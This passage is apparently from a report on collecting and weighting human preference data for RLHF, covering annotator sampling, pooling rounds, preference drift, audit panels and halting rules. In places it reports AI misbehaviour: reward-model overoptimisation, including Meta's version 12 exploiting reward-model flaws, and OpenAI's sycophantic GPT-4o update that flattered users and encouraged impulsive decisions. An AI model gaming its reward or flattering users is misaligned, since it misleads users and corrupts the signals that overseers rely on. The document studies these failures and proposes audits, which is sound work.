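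If weighting's assumptions hold, the developer can decide how many people to recruit from each group based on cost. For two equally large groups with similar variance, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to recruit in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's cost per person. If a reluctant annotator costs four times as much as a keen one, the developer should recruit two keen people for each reluctant one and weight the answers. An unbalanced pool of 500 keen and 200 reluctant people would be ideal if reluctant people cost 6.25 times as much.

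Whether to spend more than that depends on whether the extra effort reaches people who differ from others in their group. A higher payment or a home visit might bring in reluctant people who are warier than the first 200, and the weighted estimate would then improve by more than the formula implies. Paying for more of the same reluctant volunteers would not have this effect. The developer can check by comparing early and late recruits within the group before deciding how much to spend on balancing the sample.

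### Pooling rounds of RLHF

Weights adjust for who answered, but a developer also has to decide what to do with comparisons of responses from older models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a small language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a much larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between them in place of human annotators. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices and then retrained the language model against it. They could get the large model's score for any response, so they could see when the small reward model's score kept rising while this "true" score fell.

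They varied three decisions, and repeated most combinations with eight random seeds:

| Decision | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The newest round, a sample from all rounds of the same size as one round, or everything | Everything was best, and the sample slightly beat the newest round |
| Reward model for training the main model | The newest, an average of all of them, or the lowest of their scores | Little difference between the newest and the averages, though combining helped more with larger reward models |
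| Starting point for the main model | The original starting model, the previous round's model, or a point in between | The original starting model was most robust |

Overoptimisation became less severe with each round. After one round, the true score collapsed below zero once the main model had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive over the same distance, whichever comparisons the researchers had used. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

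Restarting from the original model worked best because mistakes otherwise accumulate. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its responses had also become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of responses to learn from. However, restarting wastes the earlier training and limits how much the model can change in any one round.

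Pooling all the rounds helps partly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons to learn from, while the others had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues link the result to earlier evidence that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation. Testing a same-sized sample of the pooled data against the newest round is a fairer way to judge whether old comparisons are as good as new ones, and there the mixture was only slightly ahead. Bai and colleagues' human annotators also favoured a mixture over a dataset of the same size, but that dataset came from the initial model alone. Neither result is a reason to discard old comparisons, since the only drawback of keeping them is longer training.

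Pooling reduces the influence of each new round. If rounds are equally large, the second supplies half the data collected so far, the third a third and the fourth a quarter. This may be one reason the gains shrank. If a developer finds a much better way to recruit people in the fourth round, the reward model will change only slightly unless the developer gives that round's data more weight.

The experiment can't show whether any of these choices brings a model closer to a population's preferences. A single judge with fixed preferences made every comparison, so old comparisons couldn't go out of date, and there was no minority to under-represent. The improvement from round to round means that the small reward model got better at predicting this judge. If the judge had copied the annotators in the lending example, four rounds would have brought the reward model closer to 48.6%, and its progress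 would have looked just as good.

The same caution applies if the reward model stops changing between rounds. Wolf and colleagues borrow the term "performatively stable" for a reward model that would stay the same if a developer trained the main model on it, collected new comparisons and refitted the reward model. They point out that RLHF isn't guaranteed to reach such a state, because a small change in the reward model can change the main model a lot. A stable reward model matches the annotators' preferences about the responses the main model gives after training on it, but other people may still disagree with those preferences.

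### When old comparisons should count for less

Old comparisons can become less useful because the model has changed or because people have. These call for different treatment.

If only the model has changed, an old comparison is still a correct record of which response somebody preferred, and it should normally keep its full weight. Although the new model no longer writes such responses, a developer who restarts from the original model each time will get similar ones again during training, and the reward model has to score them. Old comparisons may also be the only record of a preference. If the first round taught the model to stop giving short, blunt responses, later annotators never saw any, and dropping that round would delete the evidence that some people liked them.

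If people's preferences have changed, old answers are biased estimates of what people want now. Suppose the old round's estimate of some preference has a sampling variance of $v$, and the true figure has since moved by $d$. The combined estimate has the smallest total error if each old answer counts as this fraction of a new one:

$$\frac{v}{v + d^2}$$

With 1,000 independent old answers near an even split, $v$ is 2.5 in squared percentage points. If opinion has moved by 1 point, each old answer should count for 0.71 of a new one. The weight falls to 0.22 for a 3-point change and 0.02 for a 10-point change. With only 50 old answers on a subject, a 3-point change lowers the weight only to 0.85, because chance error is larger than the change. Old data on subjects with few comparisons is therefore worth keeping, even if it is slightly out of date.

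The developer can estimate $d$ from the anchor items but has to allow for chance. If 735 people answer an anchor item in each of two rounds, the change between rounds has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a measured change of 3 points is barely larger than the standard error. Subtracting the squared standard error from the squared change gives an estimate of 9 − 6.8 = 2.2 for $d^2$, which raises the weight of each old answer from 0.22 to about 0.5. Averaging several similar anchor items would be more reliable than using one. The developer also needs to weight the anchor answers by group first, or a change in who took part will look like a change of opinion.

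Applying a single discount for age across the whole dataset is cruder, and it can undo earlier work to make the sample representative. Suppose an expensive first round recruited 350 keen and 350 reluctant people, and a cheap second round recruited 500 and 200. Pooled without weights, the two rounds give 51.8% support for the cautious reply. If the developer gives each first-round answer a quarter of the weight of a second-round answer, support drops to 49.9% and the majority changes, because most of the reluctant people were in the first round. The developer should apply any discount for age first and then calculate the group weights, which brings the estimate back to 55%.

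The developer should store the inputs to each weight with the comparison, not just the final weight. These inputs include the annotator's group, the recruitment protocol, the chance of selection and the date. The developer will have to recalculate every weight each time it trains a new reward model, because population figures change and later rounds alter the mix of annotators.

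## Finding out whether the model has drifted from the population's values

Discounting old answers by how far opinion has moved only works if a change in the answers reflects a change in opinion. Suppose annotators choose the more cautious of two responses 50% of the time in the first round and 44% of the time in the fourth. A developer might conclude that people now prefer bolder responses, but the six-point fall has at least four possible causes:

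1. The people changed. The same annotators, shown the same two responses, would now choose differently.
2. Different people answered. The fourth round may have recruited fewer people who are wary of AI.
3. The question changed. New wording can be enough, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found in some of its experiments. So can a switch from text to speech, which *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) tested with matched text and audio versions of the same conversations.
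4. The model's responses changed. If the retrained model's two responses are both fairly bold, annotators are no longer choosing between the same things.

How the developer should react depends on why the preference data changed. If people really changed their minds, that may be a reason to change the training target. If the mix of people changed, the developer should weight the data or recruit new participants. A change caused by the interface isn't evidence about what people want. If the data changed because people were judging new responses, it may need no correction, because the reward model takes those responses as input.

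### Separating the four causes

The developer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. In this invented example, it randomly draws 500 first-round comparisons as anchor items. It keeps in touch with a fixed panel of 400 first-round annotators, who each judged 14 of these items, and in round four it asks them to judge the same 14 again in the old interface.

The developer also recruits 800 new annotators in the fourth round and randomly assigns half to the old interface and half to the new one, as in the overlap between protocols described earlier. All 800 judge 14 anchor items, and those using the new interface also judge 14 pairs of responses from the current model, mixed in with the anchors in random order.

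| People | Round | Interface | Responses | Chose the cautious response | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1 | Old | Old | 50% | – |
| Panel | 4 | Old | Old | 49% | −1 (people changed) |
| New annotators | 4 | Old | Old | 46% | −3 (different people) |
| New annotators | 4 | New | Old | 47% | +1 (new interface) |
| New annotators | 4 | New | New | 44% | −3 (new responses) |

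The changes add up to −6 points, but only one point comes from people changing their minds. A developer who attributed the whole drop to changed opinions would have made the model bolder for the wrong reason.

If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, as before, each difference between separate groups has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The panel's margin is about 1.2 points if its members change a fifth of their answers. So neither one-point change is distinguishable from zero, and the three-point changes are only just outside the margin.

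The last step works only if the anchors are a large random sample of the old comparisons. Support for the cautious response varies a lot between comparisons, so the average over four hand-picked anchors could easily be 10 points away from the average over all the old comparisons.

The table also doesn't show whether annotators prefer the new model. To find out, the developer needs mixed pairs, which contain one response from the old model and one from the new model to the same prompt, unlabelled and in random order. If annotators choose the new model's response only 47% of the time, retraining has probably made the model worse, even if each round looked normal on its own.

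Few existing datasets allow any of this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### Change and noise in a panel

People also change their answers for no lasting reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Over three to five sessions, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

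Some of the change in people's answers was more than noise. When the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, the models for the same person differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others became erratic.

A developer can estimate momentary noise by asking panel members to make the same comparisons twice in one session. If they contradict themselves on 12% of comparisons within a session and on 18% a month later, momentary noise doesn't explain about a third of the later changes. Those changes may still cancel out across the panel, leaving its overall preferences the same.

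Strong preferences appear to be steadier than weak ones. In a very small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

Dropout is a bigger problem for panels. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. If people leave because they dislike the task or the model, a panel's preferences can look stable because the people whose views changed have dropped out.

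What people say they want seems fairly stable over longer periods. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants again after two years. The share who used AI models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92% agreed that their earlier description of their ideal AI still reflected their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with your own earlier words, and fewer than half of the participants chose to edit the text.

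People's choices can also change while their stated priorities stay the same. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the original PRISM participants' stated priorities with their ratings of 29,347 responses. Features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. A panel should therefore repeat response comparisons as well as survey questions.

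Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, are more direct evidence of people's choices. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the early and final margins between the same pairs of models were strongly correlated (0.93). But these margins average over many prompts, so opposite changes on different subjects could cancel out.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

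*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of repeated rounds in a real product. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025.

Each cycle after the launch started from users' conversations with the current model. The team filtered them for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were. Some judged responses to existing conversations (static data), and others chatted with a character and judged each reply (interactive data). The team fitted reward models, retrained the main model, and tested it on randomly chosen users for a week.

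The sampling quotas resemble those used in surveys, but they balance conversations instead of people. Someone who chats for hours each day can supply many more conversations than an occasional user. Annotators provide the rankings.

Near the end of 2024, the team tested how well reward models trained up to one date predicted annotators' choices in later batches. On interactive data, they were right this often:

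| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model did no better than chance on October's interactive comparisons. On static data, reward models predicted about 55 to 62% of comparisons in later batches correctly. The first reward model to train on each of the October, November and December interactive batches got between 62.8% and 66.9% of that batch right, so noisy labels can't fully explain the September model's result. Nie and colleagues suggest that interactive conversations shift more between batches or are harder to judge.

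The bottom row helps narrow down which of the four causes was responsible. The December reward model predicted September's choices slightly better than the September model had. If annotators had changed their minds about the same kinds of response, training on the later choices should have made the earlier ones harder to predict. New kinds of comparison explain the results better, although a change in annotators could also explain them. Repeating a few hundred September comparisons in December would have helped identify the cause.

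When the team retrained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's traffic, the product's engagement depth (explained below) was 10.6% higher than when they used prompts from older traffic.

### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Meta's team compared each new version with the previous one by win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's response higher. Successful versions usually had a win rate between 50 and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from Meta's own testers and annotators. In its live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth was flat (+0.05%).

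Nie and colleagues diagnosed overoptimisation. Emoji use had also spiked around versions 11 and 12. But version 11 had just increased depth by 18.2%, which set a high standard for version 12.

The team then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. A reward model is trained on responses close to the current model's, so its scores are more reliable for small changes than for large ones. A very high win rate is therefore more likely to come from the main model exploiting a flaw in the reward model than from an enormous improvement. The team also treats a wide gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning.

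The ceiling is a sensible precaution, but it is based on one failure in eight releases. It also limits only the size of each step, so a series of small steps in the wrong direction would pass the test. If every version beat the previous one 60% of the time and the gains added up as in the Bradley–Terry formula, version 15 would beat version 8 about 94% of the time.

Some changes in the model's behavior had nothing to do with anyone's preferences. The team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't be rewarded. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Developers who find drift should therefore check the prompts before attributing the drift to annotators.

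### Engagement as a stand-in for values

Meta measured user behaviour in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight public versions improved on both, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

For an entertainment product, this is some evidence that people got what they wanted, since nobody had to come back. But depth, like approval among current users, can also rise when dissatisfied people leave. Suppose 50 users spend ten minutes a day and another 50 spend two, for an average of six. If 30 of the light users quit, the average rises 29% to 7.7 minutes, although nobody spends more time than before. Breadth would reflect their departure if they quit during the test week, but not if they quit a month later.

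In PRISM-X, engagement was a poor guide to even a simple preference between models. Participants talked to four models at once and then said which they preferred. The model they addressed first or wrote to most matched their stated favourite only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. By contrast, ratings and the amount people said they would pay for each model agreed 72.3% of the time.

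A week is also too short to tell whether people will keep liking something. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that varied in how eager they were to form a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

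Participants never found the warmer versions more helpful. They became more attached to them, as measured by how sad they felt when conversations ended, but four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. People can evidently want more of something without thinking it does them good. Comparisons have a similar weakness, because an annotator who sees a warm response only once judges it as someone would in their first session.

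Engagement is a reasonable measure of whether people use a product, but not of whether a model stays close to their values. To find that out, a developer has to ask users, preferably some weeks after they started using the model.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got past the company's checks.

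The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The company called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

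Before OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' positive response and released the update on 24 and 25 April, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to relying too much on short-term feedback.

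The trial with users was a weak check because it used much the same evidence as the training. Thumbs ratings were part of the new reward and one of the measures in the trial, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-up ratings would do well. The ratings also come only from people who choose to click, and OpenAI didn't compare them with the views of any defined population.

Meta's team found two faults in its thumbs-up data. Users often skipped the button after a useful clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, which taught a model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also tended to press it at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The team did not train the model directly on these signals and used them only to help choose between candidate responses.

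### Models that change their raters

The discussion so far has assumed that raters' opinions are independent of the model, but they may not be. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with.

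| Randomly assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the conversations caused the change. But the groups differed by 11 points at the start, which random assignment would rarely produce. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so dropout may have differed between groups. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences.

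Models can also change political opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes research in which a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found effects that lasted up to 21 days, though the conversations made people less sure of their views and never surer.

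Researchers instructed the models in these political studies to persuade, so an ordinary assistant probably has a smaller effect. But users spend far more than six minutes with a widely used assistant. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes how the effects could accumulate as users come to like a model's habits and the company retrains on their new preferences, which strengthens the habits.

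*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical model of how an AI and its users' preferences change each other. In each round, users pick favourites from the AI's outputs, the AI trains on those favourites, and the users' preferences then move towards what the AI produces. If the AI trains on nothing else, any output with a large enough early advantage eventually crowds out all the others, and the users end up preferring it.

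A simplified version with two kinds of response shows how fast this can happen. Let $d$ be the amount by which one kind's share exceeds 50%. If users choose between two outputs at a time and their tastes match the AI's latest output, a small lead changes from round to round by roughly

$$d_{t+1} \approx \eta\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{4}\right) d_t$$

$\tau$ measures how sharply users choose, and $\eta$ is the fraction of training data that users picked. The rest is reference data from outside the loop, split evenly between the two kinds. With $\tau = 1$ and no reference data, the lead grows by a quarter each round, so a share of 52% becomes about 68% after ten rounds. If reference data makes up more than a fifth of the training data, the lead shrinks.

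Real systems may need much more reference data. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always leads to one stable outcome, but at the same $\tau$, the bounds in their proof require more than 99%. Such bounds are usually far too cautious, so the true requirement is somewhere in between. Their AI also trains directly on the chosen outputs, without a reward model, and all its users share the same preferences.

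If a model has led people to prefer its style, a survey will find no gap between the model and their preferences, so an audit will miss the model's influence. To detect it, a developer can keep a random group of users on an older version for a few months, then give the same anchor items to them and to users on the new version. Outside events affect both groups alike, so a difference between their answers suggests that the model influenced them.

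### Rotating panels and benchmark surveys

The fixed panel described earlier gets smaller and more experienced with every round. Survey researchers often use a rotating panel instead, replacing some members each time. The Current Population Survey, for example, interviews a household for four months, stops for eight and then interviews it for four more, so most of each month's sample also took part the month before. Rotation limits dropout, and comparing new members with old ones shows whether taking part has changed people's answers.

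The overlap makes changes easier to detect. If a fraction $f$ of the $n$ members stay from one round to the next, and a person's two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the measured change is

$$\frac{2S^2}{n}\,(1 - f\rho)$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the answers. When people repeat 80% of their answers on an evenly split question, $\rho$ is 0.6. Keeping three-quarters of the panel then cuts the variance by 45% compared with two separate samples.

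An independent benchmark survey draws a new random sample every time, so its participants haven't spent months judging the developer's responses. An outside organisation runs it and has no stake in the release date. But the survey can't show whether individuals changed their minds, and it takes longer to run. If it covers as few prompts as the YouGov survey did, a developer could also learn to do well on the published benchmark without improving elsewhere.

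A rotating panel is better for finding out why answers changed, and a benchmark survey is better for finding out how far the model is from the population's values. A developer who can afford only one should choose the benchmark, because knowing why answers changed is of little use without knowing whether the model differs from the population. A yearly benchmark with a small rotating panel in between would be a good compromise.

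### The audit sample

Whichever survey it uses, the developer needs an audit sample, a set of people and comparisons that it never uses for training. It must not use the audit to choose between candidate models either, or the model will gradually adapt to it. The people should be a random sample of the target population. Most of the comparisons should be between two of the current model's responses to the same randomly drawn user prompt, with some mixed pairs and anchor items.

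For each comparison, the reward model predicts the share of people who will choose the more cautious response. If the predictions average 44% and 47% of the audit's answers favour caution, the gap is three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the audit needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}180$$

independent answers. About 1,070 answers would bring the margin of error down to three points, but the audit would then miss a true three-point gap half the time.

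Drift is growth in the gap between the model and the population's values, and this growth is harder to detect than the gap itself. If the gap was two points in the first round and five in the fourth, the developer would need about 4,360 answers in each of those rounds to detect the change with separate samples. If the same people judged the same comparisons both times and repeated 80% of their answers, the developer would need about 1,740 per round.

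The recruited panel that cost $100,000 in the earlier example is just large enough for a single audit. Weighting reduces its 376 members to an effective sample of about 320. If each person judges ten comparisons and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, their answers are equivalent to 2,200 independent ones.

This panel size is for an average over many comparisons. On the single comparison about lending money to a brother, the same panel would detect the 6.4-point gap only about 63% of the time. The developer should also examine large groups and sensitive subjects separately, though only larger gaps will show up there.

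### Who may halt a round

The developer should write the halting rule before it sees any results. For example:

We recommend pausing retraining if the audit finds a gap of three points or more and a second sample confirms it. Annotators can keep working during the pause, and users stay on the previous model.

The second sample is meant to prevent false alarms. With ten rounds and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. During the pause, the developer can use the panel, the anchor items and the randomised interfaces to find the cause.

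Someone who isn't responsible for the release schedule should have the power to halt a release. At OpenAI, testers who had doubts about GPT-4o could only report them, and the company weighed them against favourable user data. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when tests with users look good. That is an improvement, but the company still decides what counts as a problem.

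It would be better if the organisation that runs the benchmark survey held the audit data and reported the gap to the developer and the public at the same time. The head of the audit could then pause retraining without anyone's permission, and the company's leadership could overrule the pause only by publishing its reasons. Expert testers should also be able to call for a short pause, long enough to put their concern to the audit sample as a question. In GPT-4o's case, it might have been enough to show a few hundred people the old and new responses to users' bad ideas and ask which response they would want a friend to receive.
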